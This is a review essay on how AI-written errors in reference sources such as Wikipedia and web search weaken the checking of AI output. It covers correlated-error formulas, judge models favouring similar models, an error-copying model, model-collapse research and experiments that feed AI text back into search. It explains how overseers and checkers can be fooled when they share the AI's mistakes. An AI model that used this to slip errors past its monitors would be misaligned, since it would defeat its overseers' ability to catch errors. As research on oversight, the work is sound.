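# How serious AI contamination of reference sources is for oversight

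## Checking AI against an outside record, and the dispute over contamination

AI systems that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it) make factual mistakes, and they write them as fluently as everything else. AI oversight is the work of catching these mistakes and other bad behaviour. The overseer can be a person or another program. Overseers can rarely check a claim by observing the world directly, so they use a reference source, which is a record outside the AI system, such as Wikipedia, the scholarly literature or the results of a web search.

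AI now writes part of the outside record used to check it. Contamination means AI-written text in a reference source or, in the narrower sense that matters for checking, errors that came from AI. In an error loop, an AI system produces an error, somebody publishes it, and another system or person reads it and publishes it again. An overseer who then checks the claim may find a source that confirms the mistake. People who study the web, Wikipedia and scholarly publishing disagree about whether contamination is a tolerable nuisance or a self-reinforcing problem.

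### How overseers use reference sources

The simplest check is to have a person search the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recruited people online and showed them single sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. In a sample item, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to decide whether phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The rater searches online and picks a label such as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. Under the instructions, a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, so the rater has to decide which websites are reputable. The experiment's answer key came from better-trained raters, with three judging each sentence. If a bad web page misled most of them, the answer key would list their error as the right answer.

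Jain and colleagues also trained a Gemini model as a fact-checker. In their example, the model splits a sentence about strawberries into two claims, that they contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large share of what a person needs in a day. It then searches the web for evidence, a step engineers call retrieval, and each query gives it about five results with a short snippet from each. It copies out the useful quotes, here 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries and a recommended 40 mg a day for adults. It reasons from these quotes to a verdict on each claim and passes the sentence only if every claim passes. The team runs this procedure fifty times per sentence and takes the most common verdict. But if the runs all read the same few web pages, the vote won't remove a mistake those pages share.

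Other automated checkers differ mainly in the sources they use. *SAGE* (2025) describes two earlier ones, FActScore and SAFE, that break a long answer into small facts. FActScore compares each fact with Wikipedia pages, while SAFE runs a Google search for each. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a checker for long AI research reports that summarises the documents it finds and then puts follow-up questions to each of them. They warn that it is easy to confuse "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus", because the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The same confusion can arise when a text repeats an AI's own mistake.

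Many tests of AI accuracy grade answers against a key, without a search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 short questions drawn from an older OpenAI test. One question is which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree, and the answer in the key is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A grading model compares the AI's answer with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

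The grader looks nothing up, so the reference source is used only when the answer key is written. For a similar Google test, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, had Gemini draft the answers with a search tool. They kept only the questions for which a Wikipedia page supported Gemini's answer, and then had three people check each one against the web. If all three miss an error, it stays in the key until somebody revises the test, even if an editor corrects the Wikipedia page.

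### Why the source has to be wrong about different things

When a claim and a source disagree, the overseer knows that at least one of them is wrong and can look further. When they agree, either both are right or both have made the same mistake, and the overseer can't tell which from the agreement alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies two AI models that judge the same statements, and uses the term "false agreement" for cases where both accept the same false claim. It shows that the rate of false agreement follows exactly from each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. The same reasoning applies if a reference source replaces the second model.

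Accuracy alone doesn't make a source good for checking AI. A very accurate encyclopedia is useless for checking a particular AI if its few errors are the same ones the AI makes. A less accurate encyclopedia whose errors are unrelated to the AI's would catch nearly all of the AI's errors, though it would also raise many false alarms. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) start from a hopeful version of the same point, that where people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgements can beat either one alone.

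Journalists and intelligence analysts have long known a version of this problem called circular reporting, in which a claim seems to come from several independent sources but really comes from one. Before the Iraq war, several governments' intelligence services shared the content of forged documents about a uranium purchase in Niger, and each repetition looked like new confirmation. On Wikipedia, it happens when an editor adds a claim without a source, a journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and another editor then cites the journalist. This is how the coati, a relative of the raccoon, became a "Brazilian aardvark" in British newspapers.

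In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) apply the idea to AI research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. In their running example, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of the fictional Veramoor, and every citation leads back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. An agent that reports the date as widely documented has mistaken one source for several, though it didn't make anything up and, as Jiao and colleagues point out, the date might even be right.

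Once AI writes part of the record, the page used to check a system may have been written by that system or by a closely related one that tends to make the same mistakes. This adds to the older problem of circular reporting, in which the person who checks a rumour usually did not start it.

### AI-written, false, and false in the same way

Discussions of contamination often fail to distinguish between AI-written text in a source, false text in a source, and false text that matches the errors of the AI being checked.

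| The AI's answer | The year in the source | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1240 | 1240, in an article AI wrote | Agreement, and rightly so |
| 1240 | 1204 | A false alarm |
| 1204 | 1250 | Disagreement, so the overseer looks further |
| 1204 | 1204 | Agreement, and the error passes |

AI authorship by itself does no damage here. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that AI-written text isn't necessarily a problem if it is accurate, since other editors can tidy up the style. But detection software looks for AI authorship. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) measured contamination in this broad sense, so it doesn't show how much of the text is false.

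False text in a reference source can make a correct AI answer look wrong. The OpenAI test on which *SimpleQA Verified* is based had wrong answers in its key, Haas and colleagues report, so a model that answered one of those questions correctly would have lost a point. An overseer who meets too many false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. But the overseer can at least see that the source and the AI disagree. The check fails completely only when the source contains the same error as the AI, because then nothing prompts anyone to look again.

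Such a match can arise in several ways. The source may have taken the error from an AI, or the AI may have taken it from the source, either in training or through retrieval. Both may also repeat an old human misconception, which requires no AI-written text. Cheng and colleagues based their key on Wikipedia because they assume that every large language model has trained on it. Checking a model against Wikipedia when it has trained on Wikipedia was never fully independent, even before chatbot users began editing articles. Contamination adds to this existing overlap.

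For the same reason, a count of AI-written pages is a poor measure of the number of failed checks. Much of the content on those pages may be true, and the count misses errors that people took from a chatbot and reworded.

### The two views

Some people think contamination is manageable because editing, source reputation and the large amount of human text keep it within tolerable limits. Others think it compounds because AI errors spread by copying faster than people correct them, and the spread mostly goes unnoticed. Both views can be broken down into testable claims.

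The view that contamination is manageable depends on editors and reviewers removing most AI errors before many people read or copy them. El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, defends Wikipedia's safeguards. Human patrollers and bots review changes, editors tag unsourced claims, and the rules require a reliable published source for anything contestable. El Louadi also endorses computer scientist Amy Bruckman's idea that the more readers a page has, the harder it is to slip something false into it. If that is right, errors should be removed quickly from popular pages and last longer on obscure ones. AI might also help correct errors. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) uses AI agents to check the reference lists of human-written work, arguing that supervisors don't have time to check every reference themselves. If such tools work, AI will speed up corrections as well as errors.

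Reputation is a separate defence that could work even if editing failed. The relevant measure is exposure, the share of AI-written documents among search results, rather than prevalence, their share among all documents. A web full of AI text does little harm to an overseer whose searches return mainly established journals and reference works. Tay makes a similar argument about scholarly search in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Language models without retrieval produce hallucinated citations, references to works that don't exist, but Tay says tools that retrieve from academic collections largely avoid them. Tay also says that the open web "is already contaminated" and that AI tools which search it inherit the problem.

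The remaining claim is that human text still outweighs AI text on most questions, so there are many correct pages for each wrong one. Neither El Louadi nor Tay argues for this. For oversight, it is probably the weakest of the claims that contamination is manageable, because the overseer depends on the balance of sources for the particular question being asked. In a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little, a search can return only two or three bad pages. Even where there are twenty human pages, they provide only about as much evidence as one if they copy one another.

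The compounding view holds that the reproduction number of an AI error, the average number of new copies it produces before correction, is above one. Copying references unchecked is an old habit. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites research in which scholars had copied most of their references from other papers' lists without reading the originals. It adds that when one AI-assisted paper cites another, an invented reference can pass from machine to machine without any human checking it. The best precedent comes from El Louadi. In 1887 a Czech doctor published an article called "O úplavici" ("About Dysentery"). A German journal left out the author's name, and for some fifty years the medical literature cited a Dr. O. Uplavici who had never existed.

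A false claim can also spread through articles that don't endorse it. Liu (2026) points out in *When Generated Information Returns* that an article can report a true location and a false one as an unresolved dispute and endorse neither. The next writer, human or AI, still has the false location to draw on. Fact-checks that count only endorsed falsehoods would miss this.

Errors are also slow to correct, because an editor who fixes one page leaves its copies unchanged, and each copy has to be corrected separately. The education researcher Ben Williamson writes of "zombie citations", and Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises how he traced citations of an article he never wrote. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) warns of damage to research in general. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls the return of AI-generated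 content into the web's supply of knowledge "epistemic recursion". As a remedy, it proposes a standard for labelling web content with its origin and how much human oversight it had.

Finally, the compounding view holds that many errors are copied but never corrected, because nobody notices them. Editors will notice fewer errors if they check doubtful claims with AI tools that make the same mistakes. El Louadi describes the beginnings of this in peer review, where overloaded referees use AI to assess papers that AI helped to write.

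El Louadi defends Wikipedia's editing but also fears circular sourcing through AI-written articles, and Tay trusts academic search tools but distrusts the web, so the authors don't divide into two camps. Few of them argue a full position with oversight in mind. El Louadi asks whether students may cite Wikipedia, and Williamson is concerned with scholarship. Gorbett and colleagues do write about oversight, but their two models judge fixed claims without consulting an outside record.

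### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical models can show how much overlap in errors ruins a check and which rates of copying and correction make errors multiply, but the actual rates have to come from elsewhere. Experiments that feed AI text back into search and other models' writing can show whether an error loop occurs at all under the conditions the experimenters chose.

Surveys of the web, the press and Wikipedia estimate how much text is AI-generated, which bears on whether human text dominates but not on whether the text is true. Records of how long errors survive on Wikipedia test the claim about editors. Audits of reference lists test the claims about moderators and peer reviewers, with the advantage that a reference to a non-existent paper is indisputably false. These audits are easy to get wrong, though. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes how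 its first version mistook real references for invented ones. When software extracts references from a PDF, a lost space can make a genuine identifier look fabricated.

Tests of deployed AI systems can show which sources they retrieve and treat as reliable, and so measure exposure. Case reports, which trace one false claim from page to page, can prove that the full loop happens outside the laboratory, but they cannot show how often, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. To study unnoticed errors, a researcher has to know in advance where the errors are, for instance by planting them, and then count how many anyone finds.

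## When a shared error passes a check, and when errors multiply

Contamination can hurt oversight in two ways. When a reference source contains the same error as an AI's output, the AI's error can pass a check. The harm to that check depends on how far the AI's mistakes overlap with the source's. Copying can also add more errors to the source within a year, and how fast they accumulate depends on how quickly people and machines copy errors compared with how quickly anyone removes them.

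### The arithmetic of a single check

Take a set of claims that are all false. The AI accepts some of them, and the reference source supports some of them. False agreement is the share of the set that falls into both groups, and Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for it:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of the false claims that the AI accepts, and p₂ is the share that the source supports. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is zero if the source is equally likely to be wrong about a claim whether or not the AI is. It is positive if the two tend to be wrong about the same claims, and negative if they tend to be wrong about different ones. The square roots are standard deviations, which measure how much the AI's and the source's verdicts vary from claim to claim.

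The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest of the formula is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula rearranges the textbook definition of correlation, so it holds for any two checkers, and only the numbers put into it are open to dispute.

Suppose there are 1,000 false claims, of which the AI accepts 100 and the source supports 50. Then p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.05.

| Overlap of errors | ρ | False claims that pass | Share of the AI's 100 errors |
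|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | about 25 | 25% |
| The most possible | 0.69 | 50 | 50% |

If the errors are independent, we expect 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 shared errors. At ρ = 0.3, the correlation term is 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218, or just under 0.02, which adds about 20 more. The total can't exceed 50, because the source supports only 50 false claims. An accurate source therefore limits how many of the AI's errors can pass the check, however much the two sets of errors overlap. It becomes useless for checking an AI only if it contains all of that AI's mistakes.

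The same arithmetic shows why contamination is worse than ordinary error. When the errors are independent, 5 false claims pass. If the source then picks up 20 more errors that are unrelated human slips, its error rate rises from 5% to 7%, and about 7 false claims pass. If all 20 are instead mistakes that the AI made and somebody copied in, the error rate rises by the same amount, but 25 false claims pass. An audit that measured only the source's accuracy would find the same small decline in both cases.

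The formula doesn't cover one common outcome, where the source has nothing on the claim. The source then neither confirms nor exposes the error, so this isn't false agreement, but an overseer in a hurry may still let the error through.

### How often AI models share errors

To measure ρ between AI models, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They judged claims from five datasets, which included comparisons of numbers, popular misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers got each model's verdict both by asking it whether the claim was true and by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a verdict from the model's internal activity.

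When the models answered directly, a typical pair accepted the same 13.3% of the false claims. With probes, the figure was 9.1%. Both figures adjust for the models' habit of saying yes too often. Without that adjustment, the figure for direct answers was 30.2%. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes, so the ρ of 0.3 in the worked example is roughly what this study found between models. Probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

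In these tests, inaccuracy did more harm than correlation. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 points of the 13.3%, and correlation added the other 4. This probably wouldn't hold for a good reference source, because when both sides are accurate, p₁p₂ is tiny and most shared errors come from correlation. In the worked example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, correlation accounts for about 20 of the 25 false claims that pass.

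Having one company's model check another's, a popular precaution, helped only a little. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing an overseer should measure the errors a particular pair shares rather than rely on the models' families. Adding more checkers may not help much either. They cite a 2026 result by Guneet Kohli that a panel of nine leading models, used as judges, provides about as much independent information as two.

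Measuring shared errors normally requires someone who knows which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this, which they call the consistency floor. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement.

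Say two models judge 100 of these pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and without labels these pairs look the same as pairs both models judged correctly. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can certify a higher minimum without labels or further assumptions. In their tests, after they corrected for the yes habit, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. On three of the datasets, it accounted for only 5% to 39% of the shared errors in the probes.

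I would expect the floor to do poorly on contamination.

A page that gives the wrong founding year doesn't usually also give the right one, so a source that has copied an AI's error tends to be consistently wrong.

Rechecking only the agreed claims on which the models were least confident takes less work. When Gorbett and colleagues reviewed the least confident tenth, about 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% of a random sample. Using one model's confidence worked about as well as using two models', so an overseer could also use this method when the second checker is an encyclopedia.

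### Better models, more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a reason to doubt that the problem will fade as models improve. They built a measure of similarity called CAPA, which starts with how often two models choose the same answer and subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. This correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they are unrelated. A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a score of one is the maximum.

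Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models.

The same team had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

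In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

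Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two students who have never met will tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two good models both give the right answer and are marked as sharing an error, and such questions make up more of the recorded errors as models improve. Neither effect is enough to explain a gap as large as 60% against 33%, but both are reasons not to treat these figures as a measure of shared ignorance alone.

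Rising correlation can cancel out rising accuracy. Suppose the AI in the worked example improves until it accepts 50 of the 1,000 false claims instead of 100, while ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. About 26 false claims then pass the check, no better than before, because the source now confirms more than half of the AI's mistakes.

All three studies compare models with other models, so the correlation between a model and Wikipedia, a journal database or a page of search results has to be measured separately. It could be lower than 0.3, since people wrote most of Wikipedia and make different mistakes from machines. It could also be higher on some topics, since models learned from Wikipedia and may have picked up its errors. Goel et al. and Kim et al. also measured similarity using only fixed questions or ratings, while an overseer usually has to check free text.

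### When errors multiply

The formula describes a source at one moment. A simple stock model with invented numbers can illustrate how the source changes over time.

Let E be the number of AI errors in a reference source at the start of a month. During the month, people who use AI add i new errors. Writers and AI systems that read the source copy its existing errors at a rate of r copies per error, and editors correct a share c of them. The stock then changes each month by

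i + (r − c)E

If r is smaller than c, the stock of errors levels off at E = i/(c − r), where corrections balance additions. Suppose 100 new errors arrive each month and editors correct 10% of the stock, so i = 100 and c = 0.10. The table starts from a source with no AI errors.

| Copying rate r | r/c | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 919 | 1,908 | 1,996 | settles at 2,000 |
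| 0.09 | 0.9 | 1,136 | 4,528 | 7,006 | settles at 10,000 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1,268 | 8,167 | 23,004 | grows without limit |

The ratio r/c is the reproduction number, the average number of copies an error produces before editors correct it. An error lasts 1/c months on average and produces r copies a month. If editors correct a tenth of the errors each month, an error lasts ten months on average, and at 0.09 copies a month it produces 0.9 copies in all.

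Those copies produce further copies. When the reproduction number R is below one, each new error leads to a total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) errors, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Without copying, the stock would settle at 1,000, so the table's limits are 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 and 1,000 × 10 = 10,000.

So a reproduction number below one isn't enough to support the manageability view. At 0.9, the number of errors stays finite, but copying makes them ten times as common as they would otherwise be. The compounding view also has a weakness, because errors can grow without limit yet slowly enough for editors to notice and respond. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the stock grows by only 1% a month in the long run and takes almost six years to double.

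Researchers would also struggle to tell the two views apart by counting errors. After a year, the source that will eventually settle has 1,136 errors and the source that never will has 1,268. Any realistic count of errors on the web would be too rough to detect that difference. Researchers would do better to estimate the two rates directly, from edit histories and simulations of search.

More accurate AI would lower i, but that alone wouldn't stop errors from multiplying. Halving the number of new errors halves the stock if the reproduction number is below one, but only delays the stock's growth if it is above one. To stop the multiplication, errors have to be copied more slowly or corrected faster.

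The model's biggest simplification is that r and c stay fixed. In practice, c might rise as an error spreads, because more readers see it and one of them may know better. Or it might fall, if editors find the error repeated on ten other sites and take that as confirmation. A falling c would be worrying, because a source could start below one and drift above it.

Average rates can also hide pages where errors multiply. For example, nine out of ten errors might be on busy pages, where editors correct 20% of errors a month and writers copy 5%. The tenth might be on an obscure page, where editors correct 2% and writers copy 3%. Errors on the obscure pages would multiply, with a reproduction number of 1.5, even though the average rates give about 0.26. It is unclear whether real obscure pages behave like this, because they have fewer readers to correct a mistake but also fewer to copy it.

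### Model collapse

Most research on AI reusing AI output concerns a different loop, in which one model's text becomes training data for the next. The best-known result comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set, so that later models get reality wrong. Early on, a model loses the rare cases, or the tails of the distribution. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

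The main cause is sampling. Suppose a model mentions a certain village in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences that the first one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the village. If none does, the second model never learns of it, and neither does any later model in the chain. Common facts survive far longer than rare ones. Models also add errors, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best fit.

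Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a synthetic version of the collection, trained the next model on that version, and repeated this for several generations. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. Later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse and began to produce text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

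That last result hints at the main objection. In the bleak version of the experiment, each generation's text replaces everything before it, but training a model doesn't remove older text from the internet. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which synthetic text is added to the original data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. With replacement, the models got worse every generation, and by the eighth generation one was writing "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell.

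Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows forever. Under accumulation, each new generation's data is a smaller share of the training data, and the i-th generation adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error has an upper limit. In their experiments with models that generate faces, however, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

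### The debate since then

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of model, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the accumulation result because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. A model trained on mixed data can therefore remain somewhat worse than the one trained on real data without its error growing each generation.

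Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that this sort of confusion is widespread in the field. They read 28 papers and counted eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse and the other called it evidence against collapse.

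Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because real data stays available, datasets grow and developers get better at filtering. They calculate that, in the simple sampling model, humanity could train trillions of models before anyone noticed the start of total collapse. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper. They still expect models to lose some rare data, but don't know how much or how fast.

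Larger experiments have had mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and AI text. With large datasets, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone. AI-written textbooks did worse, and mixtures that included them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. It seems to matter whether the AI text stays close to something a person wrote. But Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so their results don't show what happens over repeated rounds.

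The newest theory deals with a more realistic case, in which developers can't tell human text from AI text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a model that repeatedly estimates the average and spread of some data. Each round adds a batch that mixes real data with the model's own output, without labels. They prove that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

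Σ (share of real data in the new batch) × (the batch's share of all data so far)

Any fixed share of real data satisfies this, even 1%. The share can even shrink slowly over time. With batches of equal size, the t-th batch makes up about 1/t of the pile. A real share that falls like 1/log t keeps the sum infinite. If the share falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and the model never recovers the truth. Even when the model does recover the truth, the estimate of the average converges more slowly than it would with real data once AI produces more than half of each new batch, and the speed drops towards zero as the AI share approaches 100%. Turgeman and Tirer take this as a reason to keep working on ways to detect and filter AI text.

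Other papers are less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues from a geometric analysis that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and a survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Still, the field has moved far from the idea that AI text will inevitably ruin future models. The open questions are how much human data is enough and what happens to rare knowledge.

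### Why a healthy model doesn't mean healthy sources

AI text could ruin the web as a reference source even if it doesn't ruin the models, so the accumulation result is not an argument for the manageability view.

Research on model collapse mostly measures average performance. A few thousand false dates and invented references among trillions of words would hardly change how well a model predicts text, but each one can make a check on that fact give the wrong result. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models trained repeatedly on AI text can stay fluent while becoming less accurate about facts.

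The theory is also too optimistic about errors. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generated data is off by random amounts, so fresh real data gradually corrects the errors. A false founding year doesn't average out, because a reader who finds 1204 on ten websites and 1240 on ten others wouldn't take the average.

Developers can also choose what their models train on, and they can keep old copies. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies have already stored large amounts of human text. *It's All Training* (2026), by a team at the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes an extreme case in which models were trained entirely on synthetic text that other AI models had generated from a fixed set of 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Errors that vandals or chatbots later added to Wikipedia would not change that training data. One model, with about 600 million parameters,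 came within 0.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests, after training on less than an eightieth as much text. It lagged well behind on some tests of broad web knowledge.

A training set can accumulate old and new text, but an overseer who opens a Wikipedia article normally sees only the current version. If a bad edit has replaced a good sentence, the overseer reads the error. The good sentence is still in the page history, but almost no one looks there. In this respect, the overseer's situation is closer to the replacement experiments than to the accumulation ones.

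Overseers could use the developers' method and check claims against a copy of Wikipedia from before chatbots became common. For settled facts, this would avoid AI errors added later. It wouldn't help with anything that has happened since, and it wouldn't remove the older overlap between models and Wikipedia.

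## Experiments that feed AI text back into search and writing

Several teams have built small artificial versions of the web, added AI-written documents, and recorded what a search returns and what an AI system then writes. Their experiments bear on two disputed claims, that search ranking keeps AI text from being seen and that errors multiply once AI systems write from each other's work.

### Search results that fill up with AI text

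The clearest experiment comes from the South Korean search company Naver. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries, and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, write twenty more documents per question. They prompted it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means making pages rank highly in search results. Each document merged a random selection of the original pages and included their distinctive keywords.

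In each of twenty rounds, the team added one synthetic document per question, which raised the synthetic share of the pool from zero to two-thirds. A ranker picked the ten best documents, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer matched the known one. The team tried both GPT-5-nano and BM25 as rankers. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and how rare those words are.

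| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten (BM25) | Synthetic share of the top ten (AI ranker) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (AI ranker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, about 80% of the top ten were synthetic, compared with the 67% expected if the rankers had chosen at random. Synthetic documents received an even larger share of the citations in the answers, at 87% with BM25 and 82% with the AI ranker. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed this shift toward synthetic sources.

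GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of the synthetic documents correct, compared with 51.7% of the pages they displaced. Because the experiment replaced worse evidence with better evidence, it can't show the effects of errors.

It's a little odd that the answers didn't improve, because if the rankers had picked at random within each group, the share of correct documents in the top ten would have risen from 52% to about 64%. One likely reason is that the synthetic documents contained nothing new. Merging a question's ten pages wouldn't produce the right answer if none of them gave it.

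The experiment does show a loss of diversity. By the end, eight of the ten results were blends of the same ten web pages, so any agreement among them would be a form of circular reporting.

Yu and colleagues never put the AI's answers back into the pool, but an earlier experiment, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), did feed answers back. It started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard question-answering datasets. Five language models first answered each question from memory, and the team added these answers to the collection as documents. After that, a search fetched five documents per question, the models wrote new answers from them, and the team added those answers too. The team ran ten rounds with several different search methods.

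By the end, human text made up less than 10% of the top fifty results. The design made this easy, because nobody added new human text, while five models that each add a document every round produce about fifty documents per question in ten rounds, all exactly on topic. As in the Naver experiment, the overall share of correct answers stayed roughly the same.

That average hid a change that matters more for oversight. In the early rounds, when the models got a question wrong, the top five results often still included a document or two with the right answer. By the tenth round, they almost never did. For questions the models got right, nearly every top result contained the right answer. By then, the models' answers switched between right and wrong on fewer than 1% of questions from one round to the next.

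In the false-agreement formula, the AI's error rate stayed the same while ρ rose towards its maximum. An overseer who used this collection to check these models would have found plenty of support for their correct answers and almost nothing to contradict their mistakes. I think this is the most worrying result in the literature on AI text in search, and a test of average accuracy would not detect it.

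When Chen and colleagues switched to stronger models as the rounds went on, the answers improved, but human text still fell from 78% to 6% of BM25's top five results on one dataset and from 87% to 19% on another.

### Answers that converge

The largest simulation of this kind comes from the company Graphite. The company advises businesses on how to appear in AI search, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, so it benefits if clients believe that published articles sway AI answers. In *RAG Collapse*, its researchers Druck and Smith (2026) put 1,019 questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from the same set of web pages. The researchers had the model expand one or more of the answers into online articles, which then replaced or joined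 the original pages.

In 79.6% of 1,528 runs, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. In the most realistic version, where the AI articles competed with the original pages in a search, about three-quarters of the runs still converged. Without AI articles, the answers stayed as varied as before. Which content survived depended largely on chance. All ten of the first answers about the best video games of all time mentioned *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did.

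We can learn little about errors from this. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions, because these have one right answer and the replies should agree. They also added no new human text. If a chatbot always recommends the same streamers, that is not a serious problem for fact-checking.

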